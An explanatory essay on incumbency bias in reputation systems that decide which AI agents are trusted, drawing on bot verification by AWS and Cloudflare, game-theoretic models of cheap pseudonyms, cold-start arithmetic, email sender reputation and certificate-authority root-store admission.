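# Incumbency bias in reputation systems that decide which AI agents are trusted

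## How a missing track record becomes a disadvantage

A reputation system records how a party has behaved and uses the record to decide how to treat that party next. Examples include seller ratings on a marketplace and filters that judge unknown senders of email. Websites, shops and payment companies now apply such systems to AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that acts on websites, tools or other agents for a person or an organisation. These systems tend towards incumbency bias, which means they treat an established party better than a newcomer who would behave equally well, because of the established party's age, size or prior listing.

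Suppose two AI shopping agents visit an online shop in the same minute, and the shop uses the firewall sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm. Both agents request pages at a modest pace, follow the shop's rules and pay for what they order. Both also identify themselves as AI agents and sign their requests with a cryptographic key. The firewall finds the first agent's key in its directory, labels the agent verified and lets it in. It finds no entry for the second agent's key, so it labels that agent an unknown bot and blocks it.

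This example applies real rules to an invented shop and invented agents. AWS (2025) announced in November that its firewall would admit verified AI agents by default, and its documentation includes a separate label for a signature whose key is missing from the directory. Before version 4.0.0 of these rules, according to a guide from AWS, the default was to block AI bots, so the change admitted only agents that AWS could verify. Refusing the second agent also affects its developer, who builds the model or agent, and its operator, who runs the agent and answers for its traffic.

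### Authentication, track record and allowlist

Authentication proves who is acting but not whether they behave well. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signatures for bots. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, puts tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots outside its scope.

A track record is the stored history of a party's conduct that a reputation system uses. In *Tempting the Agent*, an economic model of reputation among AI agents, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) distinguish a track record's level (how favourable the evaluations are) from its depth (how much evidence supports them), and assume that both attract business. An agent with ten perfect jobs may have the same score as one with ten thousand, but few buyers would treat them alike.

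An allowlist is a list of parties that a site admits by default, while it blocks, checks or slows everyone else. Proving its identity doesn't guarantee a bot a place on the list. At AWS, "verified" means roughly that the company knows who the bot is, but AWS has a separate label for bots that are similar except that end users may trigger them directly, and its rules treat those bots as unverified. At Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, "verified" means roughly that the company knows who the bot is and has seen no bad behavior from it. *Verified bots*, a Cloudflare documentation page last updated in July 2026, requires a bot to identify itself honestly and avoid abuse, which includes obeying a site's crawling instructions and keeping its request rate reasonable.

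Both companies act as gatekeepers, meaning that their decisions to admit or refuse a party bind many others. According to an AWS blog post, the company's firewall sorts more than 650 types of AI bots and agents into verified and unverified. Site owners can override this sorting with a custom rule, but it applies by default if they never open the settings.

Authentication can help newcomers as well as hurt them. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), a discussion draft for the same working group, notes that sites now recognise bots mostly by their network addresses. A small operator on rented cloud servers loses any reputation it has built when its addresses change. With a signature, its agent could keep its record. The draft also describes the concern that once signatures are standard, sites may demand them from every bot, which would make new bots harder to introduce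 and could push some markets towards a few large players. Nottingham takes no side, and the group had not settled the dispute when the draft appeared in April 2026.

### Why distrust of strangers can be rational

Site owners have reasons to be wary of bots. Needham and Craig (2025), in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases*, told the standards body that about 23% of requests to the BBC's website came from bots, despite robots.txt instructions meant to keep many of them away, and that some bots overwhelmed smaller servers. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, lists security, deliberate policy, and error among the reasons sites block agents. The errors occur when a site's software mistakes an agent for a scraper that copies content in bulk.

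These reasons justify caution about bots in general, but extra caution about new bots needs a further argument, which depends on how easily a bad actor can change its name. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. A Sybil attack means one party creating many identities to fake support or a good record. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* showed that such attacks are always possible without a logically central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions too extreme to hold in practice. AI agents make both tricks easier because, as Gatta and colleagues point out, software can automate the creation and coordination of identities.

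*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when people can change names for free. Its model is a repeated game that pairs players at random in each round. Each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After every round, a fixed share of players, α, leaves for reasons of their own and the same number of new players joins, so the average player stays for 1/α rounds. Everyone can see the full history of every name but not who is using it, so a cheat who returns under a new name looks exactly like a genuine beginner.

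If names were permanent, players could easily sustain cooperation by trusting newcomers and punishing anyone who has just cheated for one round. This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect the payoff of 2 and return as a trusted newcomer. In theory, a harsher rule deters cheating by permanently ending cooperation for everybody after a single offense. But people press the wrong key, connections drop, and a few players enjoy causing disruption. When Friedman and Resnick add a small probability of such errors to the model, cooperation under the harsh rule collapses almost at once.

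The convention that survives is called "paying your dues." Veterans in good standing cooperate with each other, and newcomers cooperate with everyone. Veterans cheat newcomers just often enough that starting over under a new name isn't worthwhile.

If errors are rare and the population is large, the required frequency is q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)), which makes the gain from cheating equal to the expected loss. Cheating a cooperative partner gains 1. The cheater reaches the next round with probability 1 − α and must play it as a newcomer. Against a veteran who collects dues, the cheater then loses 2 (an income of −1 instead of 1). Against another newcomer, the cheater loses 1, because only a veteran could have collected dues from that partner. Averaged over the possible partners, the loss is 2 − α whenever dues are in force.

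If the average player stays for ten rounds, α is 0.1 and q is about 0.58, so veterans cheat the newcomers they meet somewhat more than half the time. A newcomer's first round is worth about −0.05 on average, while a veteran's round is worth about 1.06, a little more than honest cooperation alone would yield.

The average value per round across all players is 1 − α/(2 − α), where 1 would be perfect cooperation. With α at 0.1, that is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that when α is below 0.3, errors are rare and the population is large, no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that no player could gain by abandoning alone) does noticeably better. In any equilibrium that comes close, nearly all the cheating must also be by veterans against newcomers. Letting newcomers start with small stakes and work up is gentler but wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

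In this model, the arrangement that best protects everyone also benefits incumbents. A rule that favours established parties may be the most efficient defence available, but those parties would have good reason to support it even if it were not.

The loss grows with turnover, from about half a percent of the total when 1% of players are replaced each round to about 14% when 25% are replaced. Similarly, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, modelled networks whose users share resources directly and found that penalising all newcomers seriously harmed performance only when users came and went quickly. Because a developer can launch and retire an AI agent in an afternoon, the loss among AI agents may well be at the high end of this range.

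One alternative to dues that Friedman and Resnick consider is an explicit entry fee for each name, which serves the same purpose. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a payment scheme for AI agents in which a new agent gains its first trusted link through a designated root of trust, and it interprets that step as a market entry cost. Fees are a problem because people value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given fee matters a hundred times less to some players than to others, so a fee high enough to keep the rich honest drives the poor away. Similarly, a fee that would deter a well-funded fraudster from misusing agents could shut out a small developer.

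Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a name that a person can obtain only once in each setting. An intermediary checks that the applicant has not already had one, then signs the new name without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Participants no longer need to distrust beginners, and full cooperation returns. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that the intermediary would be a monopolist, and suggest auctioning the position, fixing the fee by contract and auditing the winner.

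The argument is strong within its assumptions, two of which matter a great deal for AI agents. The first is that participants can discard their names for free. An anonymous agent with a wallet address can do this, but a startup with a registered company, a bank account and named directors cannot. A system that treats both alike imposes dues on the startup that the model does not justify. The second assumption is that the players are equally capable. Reputation in this model gives people a motive to behave, but it does not reveal who is better at the work. Buyers choosing among agents usually want to know both how an agent will behave and how capable it is, and assessing capability requires a different calculation.

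### The cold start in numbers

In the cold-start problem, buyers pass over a newcomer because it has no record, which keeps it from building one. Among agents, this can affect both sides of a market. *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system that rates sellers from payment histories, leaves a new seller unrated until at least one buyer with relevant history has adopted it, and suggests that new buyers might begin from curated allowlists. New buyers, who have no habits yet, would then not see sellers missing from those lists.

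To see how large the handicap can be, suppose buyers estimate each agent's success rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about an unknown rate. They start every agent at Beta(8, 2), as if it had already succeeded eight times and failed twice, so its initial estimate is 8/10, or 0.80. Buyers then add real successes and failures to these counts.

An incumbent has completed 1,000 jobs and succeeded in 980, so its estimate is (8 + 980)/(10 + 1,000) = 988/1,010, or 0.978. A newcomer has a true success rate of 0.995, which no buyer knows. It would fail 5 times in 1,000 jobs on average, where the incumbent failed 20 times. If the newcomer gets work and never fails, its estimate after n jobs is (8 + n)/(10 + n), which rises from 0.8 as n grows.

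| Flawless jobs completed | Newcomer's estimate | Incumbent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.978 |
| 40 | 0.960 | 0.978 |
| 81 | 0.9780 | 0.9782 |
| 82 | 0.9783 | 0.9782 |

The better agent needs 82 flawless jobs to overtake the incumbent. Even with a true success rate of 0.995, it has only about a two-in-three chance of completing them without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 128 jobs. If buyers always pick the agent with the highest estimate, the better agent gets no jobs, so its estimate stays at 0.80 and the incumbent keeps the market despite failing four times as often.

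A buyer with a single job to place is being reasonable in choosing the incumbent. If Beta(8, 2) accurately describes newcomers' success rates, only about 1.5% of them exceed the incumbent's estimated rate, and fewer than one in a thousand reach 0.995. Giving one job to a random newcomer adds 0.18 expected failures in exchange for a small chance of finding a better agent. The low starting estimate is justified caution, because it reflects how newcomers perform on average and is updated as evidence comes in.

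One source of the bias is how buyers choose agents. If buyers sent 5% of their jobs to untested agents, a lone newcomer would receive its 82 jobs by the time the market had placed 1,640. But when records are public, a single buyer has little reason to do this, because it bears any failures while everyone else sees the results without taking that risk. Field experiments on online marketplaces have tested what happens when someone pays for a newcomer's first job.

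*Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a method of ranking agents by use and competence, and proves that an agent with no history always keeps a score above zero. This guarantee is weak because the minimum score comes from a starting weight that all agents share. If the system divides that weight equally, each newcomer's portion shrinks as the number of agents grows, and a buyer who looks only at the top of the ranking won't see agents with the minimum score.

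The starting estimate can be wrong. Suppose newcomers in a market succeed 95% of the time. If the system started them at Beta(19, 1) to match, the newcomer in the example would need 29 flawless jobs. Keeping Beta(8, 2) would require 53 more jobs without protecting anyone. An operator who set the starting value years ago, when most newcomers were spam bots, may never have checked whether it is still accurate.

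Some rules ignore evidence of performance altogether. A minimum age, or a requirement that a party already be on another list, treats a newcomer with 82 flawless jobs the same as one with none. Vouching, where an established party lends its standing to a newcomer, can shorten the wait but changes who benefits. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) tested such a scheme, RepuLink, on data from a consumer review site. In that test, a new member endorsed mainly by high-reputation members started with a high score, and one endorsed by low-reputation members started with a low score. This is a sensible inference, but it means that two equally good newcomers can start with very different scores because of whom they know.

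### Four questions to ask of any system

When an unknown agent first arrives, caution and incumbency bias lead to the same refusal. Four questions help to tell them apart: what the newcomer must supply, who decides, whether a refused party can appeal, and whether an incumbent loses its place for misconduct.

Requirements for newcomers should reflect the risk they pose. A careful developer can provide a signature, a test result or a deposit on its first day, but not three years of history, so requiring that history keeps out careful and careless developers alike. Gatta and colleagues find that deposits forfeited for misconduct can reduce the incentive to cheat while making honest operation more expensive.

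A site owner who blocks a good agent loses a customer, so the owner has some reason to reconsider. A gatekeeper that also sells agents, or takes fees from those already admitted, has less reason to reconsider because it may gain from the refusal.

Appeals matter because a site sees the damage when it admits a bad agent, but gets no data that could correct the mistake when it turns away a good one. Nottingham observes that clients wrongly blocked by network address usually have no information about why they were blocked or what they should do.

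Asking about misconduct tests whether the newcomer's sacrifice achieves anything. In Friedman and Resnick's model, dues deter cheating only because a veteran who cheats owes them again in the next round. Without that penalty, newcomers' dues protect no one. A long record can remove the penalty without anyone intending it. The incumbent in the example, with its 980 successes, could fail its next 225 jobs in a row and still have an estimate no lower than that of an untried agent.

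## Email: how mail providers judge an unknown sender

Mail providers have had to judge unknown senders since the mid-1990s, when bulk advertisers discovered that they could email anyone, under any name, for almost nothing. The protocol that carries email dates from 1982 and originally gave receiving servers no way to check who was sending. Engineers added checks later, and a new company's mail server now faces several before anyone reads its first message.

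### From connection to inbox

Before it sends anything, the company should publish three records in DNS, the public directory that links internet names to machines. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for the company's domain, such as example.com. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the company's server signs each message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key in DNS. Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), a message passes if the domain in the "From" line, which the reader sees, matches a domain that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. The DMARC record also specifies whether receiving servers should take no action on messages that fail, put them in the spam folder, or reject them.

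SPF, DKIM and DMARC records authenticate a domain, much as Web Bot Auth, the proposed signature standard for bots, would authenticate an AI agent. Both a careful newcomer and a spammer can publish all three on their first day. Many established domains do only the minimum. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports that 458,467 of the million most popular domains on the web had a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those asked receivers to quarantine or reject every failing message.

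The receiving server often looks up the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, before it accepts any of the message's text. It checks the address against a blocklist, a shared database of servers that have sent spam, and refuses the message if it finds a match. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *HADES Attack*, measured how common this is using 190 million bounce messages that Coremail, a Chinese email company with more than 20,000 business customers, received between June 2022 and September 2023. Servers for 307,244 domains named a blocklist in their refusals, and about 90% of those domains used lists from one organisation, Spamhaus. The researchers also got their own test server onto the Spamhaus list and sent mail from it to 15 popular providers, seven of which rejected more than 99% of its messages.

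Old servers get onto blocklists too. Blocklist operators plant addresses that no person uses, known as spam traps, and list any server that sends mail to them. Li and colleagues found that up to 77% of the outgoing servers of popular domains had been on a blocklist at some time, and concluded that a server's age was not a significant factor in listing. They did not compare listing rates for old and new servers, so their findings show that a long record doesn't keep a server off the lists, but not that old and new servers are treated equally.

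Once an address is listed, though, size helps. A company with one server loses most of its outgoing mail when a widely used blocklist adds that server's address, while a company with hundreds of servers can keep sending from the others. Most blocklists remove an address automatically, and the test servers came off after seven to 30 days. Of the 29 operators the researchers examined, three charged for early removal, up to $500. Another accepted removal requests only from the listed address, which shut out hosting customers who do not control their shared server.

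Some receivers also use greylisting, answering a first attempt with a temporary error and waiting for the sender to try again. Properly configured servers retry after a few minutes, but many spam programs never do. Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues (2022), in *Not that Simple*, tested greylisting by asking volunteers to send mail to specially configured addresses and by collecting spam on expired domains they had registered. It cut spam by about half and did not affect regular delivery, apart from the delay. Greylisting is cautious without incumbency bias, because any competent newcomer can pass the test within minutes without a track record.

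A message that gets this far still has to pass the provider's filter, which uses the sender's reputation as well as the message's content. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Gmail tracks sending volume and recipients' feedback for each domain and IP address. Spam reports lower a domain's reputation over time, and mail from an address in the recipient's contacts is less likely to land in the spam folder. An unknown sender has no feedback and is in few people's contacts.

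Passing authentication therefore does not guarantee delivery. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes a DMARC failure as one of several factors in the decision. For *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), researchers ran nodes in residential proxy networks, which route other people's traffic through household internet connections, and studied the spam that passed through them. Receiving servers rejected 76% of the spam attempts that got as far as sending a message. Among the failures, 69.49% came from content filters, 30.19% from blocklists and only 0.31% from failed authentication. A server usually gives only one reason for a refusal, so some messages counted under content filters or blocklists might also have failed authentication.

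Mail from honest senders can also bounce even when it meets every authentication policy. Hager and Petrlic studied such mail and traced the errors to DNS. Some organisations, especially large ones, had published so many DNS records that the oversized answers broke the SPF check. DKIM keys longer than 2,000 bits could cause the same problem, although Google recommends keys of 2,048 bits. A new sender could easily mistake these failures for distrust.

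### Gmail's rules and the climb to 5,000 a day

Google requires everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM, encrypt the connection and keep the spam rate below 0.3%. This rate is the share of messages that recipients report as spam. Google calculates it daily and advises senders to stay under 0.1%. A domain that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal accounts within 24 hours becomes a bulk sender permanently, even if it later sends less. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

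Most of these requirements apply regardless of a domain's age, but Google set a faster enforcement schedule for new domains when it introduced its bulk rules in 2024. It phased in enforcement for bulk senders, starting with temporary errors on a small portion of non-compliant mail, then gradual rejection from April and further requirements from June at the earliest. The May 2024 version of the FAQ put new domains on an "accelerated timetable". Google counted a domain as new if its daily volume to personal Gmail accounts had never exceeded 5,000 messages since the start of 2024. Read literally, this includes a domain registered in 1998 but never used for bulk mail. Two senders with the same fault could therefore get different treatment because one had been sending in bulk for longer.

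Google's FAQ says its new rules apply to new domains on an accelerated timetable, which is an explicit incumbency bias. This has a fair defence, since established senders had to rebuild working systems while newcomers could follow the rules from the start, but the defence weakens as the transition recedes. The wording about new domains was still in the FAQ in August 2026, although Google had replaced the schedule beside it with a table of current penalties. The practical gap has probably narrowed, but Google has never published how much faster the accelerated timetable runs.

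The advice on volume affects newcomers more. Google tells senders to start with a low volume to engaged recipients and increase it slowly, and warns that those without a history of large volumes may hit limits if they suddenly double what they send. Google's help page *Top 10 Gmail sender issues*, which the email blog Spam Resource described in July 2026 as recently published, gives 25% to 100% as a common daily increase. Google offers this figure to senders recovering from deferrals (temporary refusals), not as a schedule for new domains, but it is the nearest thing to an official pace.

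Suppose a new domain sends 100 messages on day 0 and increases its volume by 25% each day. On day n it sends 100 × 1.25ⁿ messages, so it passes the bulk threshold on day 18, when it sends 5,551. If it doubled its volume every day, the top of Google's range, it would pass the threshold on day 6. A domain that needs to send 100,000 messages a day would take 31 days at the slower pace. For honest senders who follow the advice and meet no other obstacle, the wait is a matter of weeks. The same advice applies to an old company that wants to send far more than usual, so the rule protects against sudden bursts from anyone.

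The spam limit is harder on small senders than it looks, because one complaint weighs more when there are fewer messages.

| Day of the ramp | Messages sent | Spam rate after one complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 5 | 305 | 0.33% |
| 6 | 381 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 931 | 0.11% |
| 11 | 1,164 | 0.09% |
| 18 | 5,551 | 0.02% |

Suppose recipients complain about one in 2,000 of a new sender's messages, or 0.05%, which is half of Google's recommended ceiling of 0.1%. The sender sends about 4,255 messages on days 0 to 10, so it has an 88% chance of getting at least one complaint in that period, and any complaint would put that day's rate above 0.1%. It has a 43% chance of exceeding 0.3% on at least one day before day 6. An established sender with the same complaint rate and 100,000 messages a day would get about 50 complaints daily, and would almost never come near the 100 needed to reach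 the ceiling.

Google does not disclose whether Gmail acts on spam rates from such small samples. A sensible filter would discount them, just as buyers who start from a prior estimate would barely react to one failed job, but a new sender cannot find out whether Gmail does. Senders can see their spam rate and reputation in Postmaster Tools, Google's free dashboard, but Google warns that it may show no data for domains with little traffic. Google cites privacy as the reason and does not state the minimum. A sender may also need a certain volume of mail before Google can analyse a request for help made through its contact form. In the FAQ, Google limits mitigation, meaning help with a delivery problem, to bulk senders that meet every requirement. Small senders can therefore have both less information about their reputation and less access to help.

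### What the measurements leave open

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how much worse a new sender fares than an old one with the same configuration, the same messages and equally willing recipients. It would require pairs of domains that differ only in their sending history, and test mailboxes at the main providers. The blocklist study comes closest, though it wasn't designed to test this. Before Li and colleagues put their new server on any list, they made sure that all 15 providers could receive its mail. The providers therefore weren't blocking all unknown senders, at least at low volumes, but this doesn't show whether the messages would have reached the inbox at commercial volumes.

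Researchers have measured concentration among mail providers much more thoroughly. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) identified the company that receives mail for each of 93,538 popular domains, 580,537 ordinary .com domains and 3,496 American government domains. The study combined DNS records with the mail servers' greetings and security certificates, because a DNS record can make it look as if a domain runs its own mail server when Google handles its mail. It took nine snapshots of the popular and .com domains between June 2017 and June 2021.

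*Who's Got Your Mail? Google and Microsoft, Mostly* found that Google handled mail for 28.5% of the popular domains and Microsoft for 10.8% by the end of the study period, according to the university's summary (Patringenaru, 2021). Their shares had risen by 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points. More than a quarter of the domains that stopped running their own mail moved to one of the two. Later counts cover different populations, and the results vary considerably with the choice of domains.

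| Count | Domains | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patringenaru, June 2021 | 93,538 popular domains, present since 2017 | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | About 659,000 popular domains | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| DNS Archive, 2026 | 30.3 million domains | 12.0% | 9.6% |

The last row comes from DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026), which covers both obscure and well-known domains. Google's lower share in Berezin's count does not mean that it lost customers, since that count includes many less popular domains. In Berezin's own series, the share of domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, though he cautions that the older part uses a somewhat different list of popular sites.

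These studies record where domains receive mail, so the decline does not prove that new servers cannot get their mail accepted. A company may move its mail to Google because that is cheaper, safer or less work than running a server. For their popular and .com sets, Liu and colleagues also included only domains present throughout the four years, so those two sets contain no newcomers. But two companies hold the mailboxes behind more than a third of popular domains, so a change to either one's filter affects almost everyone who sends mail.

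### The complaint and the reply

People who run their own mail servers have said for years that the system shuts them out. In *The Death of Decentralized Email*, a former engineer at the email marketing company Bronto Software argues that nobody can now run one successfully from home, from a rented cloud machine or even from their own data centre, because a neighbour's spam or a hacked account will eventually get the server's address banned.

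This is too strong as a universal claim. Sean Kamath still runs a pair of servers for fewer than ten family domains. He commented on Berezin's article that Google usually marks his mail as spam and that Hotmail claims he is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the Hotmail message almost always refers to Microsoft's internal list, which outsiders cannot look up. Microsoft has a removal form, and by his account it does release small senders, though sometimes it doesn't answer or sends a canned reply. OutVoice, a firm with four employees, had a similar experience with Google. Its newsletter's open rate fell from around 80% to 10%, and IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* quotes someone at the firm as saying that filling in Google's form was like "screaming into the void". OutVoice already had readers and a record, so its case is more about being small than about being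 new.

As Bronto grew from sending a few hundred thousand messages a day to more than 100 million, it hired specialists to maintain contacts at internet providers and blocklist operators. When mail stopped arriving, they could call someone, which a two-person startup could not do even if it had cleaner sending habits.

Filtering does work, as the Bronto engineer concedes. By the engineer's estimate, spam still makes up more than half of all email, but most people see little of it. The percentages in Hostinger's *Our one-billion-email analysis will make you think differently about your inbox* imply that the web host rejected about 56% of the mail it examined. A provider that accepted mail from every unknown sender would quickly fill its users' inboxes with spam.

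Still, effective filtering doesn't show that every obstacle to newcomers was necessary. Greylisting removed half the spam with a test that takes minutes. The engineer also describes Hashcash, a scheme Adam Back proposed in 1997, in which the sender's computer must solve a small puzzle for every recipient. The puzzle takes the same work for a newcomer as for an old company, and that work becomes a burden only in bulk. Hashcash failed because, unless nearly everyone adopted it together, receivers that insisted on it would have rejected huge amounts of legitimate mail, whereas any administrator could switch on a reputation filter without waiting for others.

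### Renting a reputation

Most new companies avoid the problem by paying a sending service such as Amazon SES or SendGrid. The customer adds the service to its SPF record and sends through the service's servers, whose IP addresses already have a history. *The state of email infrastructure* (2026), an earlier report from the same measurement project as Berezin's article, found that 5.86% of popular domains authorised Amazon SES and 4.66% SendGrid. The service vouches for its customers for a fee, much as an established certificate authority vouches for a new one by cross-signing its certificate.

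An email service's customer gets only part of a reputation by sending from a shared IP address. Gmail also keeps a record for the customer's own domain, which starts empty, and Google does not accept allowlist requests from email providers. The shared address's reputation can also get worse, because every sender on it affects the others. When the address reaches its quota, mail from all of them stops. Google holds the service responsible for its clients and tells it to remove spammers immediately, which gives the service a reason to screen newcomers itself.

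Sending services don't screen out every bad actor. Hostinger attributes 6.83% of the mail it rejected to bad actors using sending services and similar infrastructure, and names Amazon SES and SendGrid among the trusted platforms they exploit. Receivers have good reason to be lenient with these platforms, because blocking one of their addresses also blocks the honest customers who use it. A small company whose only server sends spam gets no such leniency. Residential proxies are a criminal way to use someone else's reputation. As *Shining Light into the Tunnel* explains, they let a spammer move quickly to a new address with a better reputation. Whitewashing of this kind is a large part of why providers distrust an address with no history.

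An ordinary newcomer can mostly get past the reputational barrier in email by paying a subscription to use an established sending service's reputation. This is much better than exclusion, and it keeps honest companies in business from their first week. But the fees go to firms that are already known, and a new sending service has to build its own reputation from nothing to compete with them.

### From open blocklists to closed forums

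The rules for judging email senders used to be easier to challenge. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, August 2026), which compares spam filters with ad blockers, recommender systems and automated financial advisers, traces how that changed. Volunteers ran the early blocklists, such as Spamhaus and SpamCop, and any server operator could subscribe. The criteria were relatively transparent, and people who objected to a listing could contest it in public forums or in court. But the lists made serious mistakes, sometimes blocking whole ranges of addresses and with them entire regions or providers.

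From the mid-2000s, spammers took over large numbers of home computers, which gave them many more addresses to send from. Big providers responded by training classifiers on the mail of all their customers, data that no volunteer had. The main coordinating body became M3AAWG, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, which restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings. Inboxes became much cleaner. Gamba and colleagues argue that over the same period, senders and users lost the organised ability to challenge the criteria, because they could no longer see the evidence or take part in the discussions. They do not claim that cleaner inboxes required this loss, and their cases cannot settle whether they did.

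Their history is persuasive about the classifiers but oversimplifies the blocklists a little. They describe the open lists as displaced, but Li and colleagues found that 53 of the 100 domains receiving the most Coremail traffic still used Spamhaus well into the 2020s. The older system wasn't especially transparent by then either. The blocklist study describes its operation as diverse and often opaque, and spam traps work only while they stay secret. Some secrecy protects users, since spammers who knew the exact criteria would write to fit them. The argument about appeals is stronger, because a provider can keep its detection methods private and still give a refused sender a reason and a reply.

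Gamba and colleagues see the same pattern forming around AI agents. Their example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. A governing board of top-tier members decides on budget, strategic investment and membership criteria. Those members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. User organisations have no formal seat, and a party harmed by a decision has no formal way to contest it.

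The parallel is loose, because the protocol specifies how an agent connects to a service and does not rate agents or decide which to trust. Companies that monitor agent traffic across many websites are a closer counterpart to Gmail's classifier, and two of them, AWS and Cloudflare, sit on the board. The timing is more worrying. Blocklists had about eight years of open, messy practice before M3AAWG existed, long enough for outsiders to learn how the system worked and to organise. The agent protocol had an industry board within about two years of its release, before any comparable community had formed. Gamba and colleagues think there is still time to add seats for users and a formal way to challenge decisions, because the specifications are new and few people have formed habits around them.

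## Certificate authorities: how a new issuer gets browsers to trust it

A browser either accepts a new issuer's web certificates or puts a full-page warning in front of every site that uses them. The issuer therefore can't build a reputation gradually, as a new mail server can by starting with a few messages.

A certificate authority (CA) checks that whoever requests a certificate controls a website's name, such as example.com. It then signs a certificate that ties the name to the site's public key. The browser uses the key to confirm that it has reached the real site and to encrypt the connection. Like the DNS records that authenticate email, a certificate only establishes identity, so a fraudulent shop can get one as easily as an honest one.

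Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program that decides which certificate authorities (CAs) their browsers accept. Browsers ship with a root store, a list of accepted root certificates, each holding one CA's public key. CAs usually use their root keys only to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys then sign the certificates of websites. When somebody visits a site, the browser follows the signatures upward until it reaches a root in its store, and warns the visitor if it finds none. Chrome's program has 43 CA owners, according to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026).

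The list is short partly because any CA on it can normally issue a certificate for any website in the world, so one careless or corrupt CA endangers people who have never dealt with it. The harm is much smaller when a mail provider wrongly admits a spammer.

### Getting into a root store

An applicant to Mozilla first generates its root key in front of an auditor and publishes its policies. It must pass an independent audit and explain in writing how its inclusion would benefit Mozilla's users. Then it files a request in a database that the browser makers share. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Overview* gives ideal durations for each stage.

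| Stage | Ideal duration |
|---|---|
| Applicant prepares its request | 2–8 weeks |
| Mozilla checks that the file is complete | 1–3 weeks |
| Mozilla reviews policies, audits and technical operation | 6–12 weeks |
| Public discussion on a mailing list | 6 weeks |
| Decision and release in Firefox | 6–12 weeks |

Mozilla puts the ideal total time for an application at four to eight months, but its *CA/Application Process* gives a typical time of up to two years for a CA that is new to the program.

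Some of the difference comes from the order in which Mozilla reviews applications. Mozilla's *CA/Prioritization* reserves the top class for applicants with a good compliance history that are either replacing a root already in the store or have approval to operate under another CA. A newcomer that meets neither condition cannot reach that class, however good its application. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* also lists a score in the bottom two classes as a warning sign that can lead to refusal.

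Google promises no processing time, and under its *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) it may refuse an applicant without giving a reason. This is a weaker guarantee than Mozilla's process, which has a public discussion followed by a one-week last call. A CA must also complete at least one full audit before it applies to Google, and the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) says that audit should cover at least 180 days. A new CA that follows this policy therefore operates for about six months without being accepted by any browser before it can apply.

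The same policy creates a cold-start problem. Google judges whether a root is worth its risk mainly by real-world use: active issuing, certificates found across the internet, and Chrome connections that rely on them. A root outside the store has almost no such use.

Google also holds applicants to some rules years before it applies them to existing members. Since September 2022 it has required newly added hierarchies to issue certificates only for websites, but it did not start removing older mixed-use ones until June 2026. Applicants have had to support automatic renewal since February 2025, while existing CAs have until March 2027. A transition makes sense because sudden enforcement against an existing CA would break the sites that depend on it, but two to four years is a long time to hold newcomers to a stricter standard than their competitors.

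Some rules work against established CAs. Google removes any root whose key is more than 15 years old, on a schedule that began in April 2026, and Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets the same limit for websites. From September 2027, Google will also allow each CA owner only two roots. But an owner that replaces a root must first have the old one sign the new one, so that browsers accept the new root immediately. Established CAs do this routinely, but a newcomer has no trusted root and must find another CA to sign its own.

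### Let's Encrypt and IdenTrust's signature

The Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, announced Let's Encrypt in November 2014. Its backers included Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco and Akamai. Let's Encrypt planned to issue certificates automatically and for free, while other CAs sold them. It issued its first certificate on 14 September 2015, but no browser accepted it.

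On 19 October 2015, IdenTrust, a CA that the main browsers already accepted, cross-signed Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates. Cross-signing works because two certificates can have the same name and public key but different signatures. One version of Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificate was signed by its own new root, ISRG Root X1, and the other by IdenTrust's older root, DST Root CA X3. A browser without the new root in its store could follow the signatures to the old one and accept the site. When Let's Encrypt opened to the public on 3 December, its certificates worked almost everywhere.

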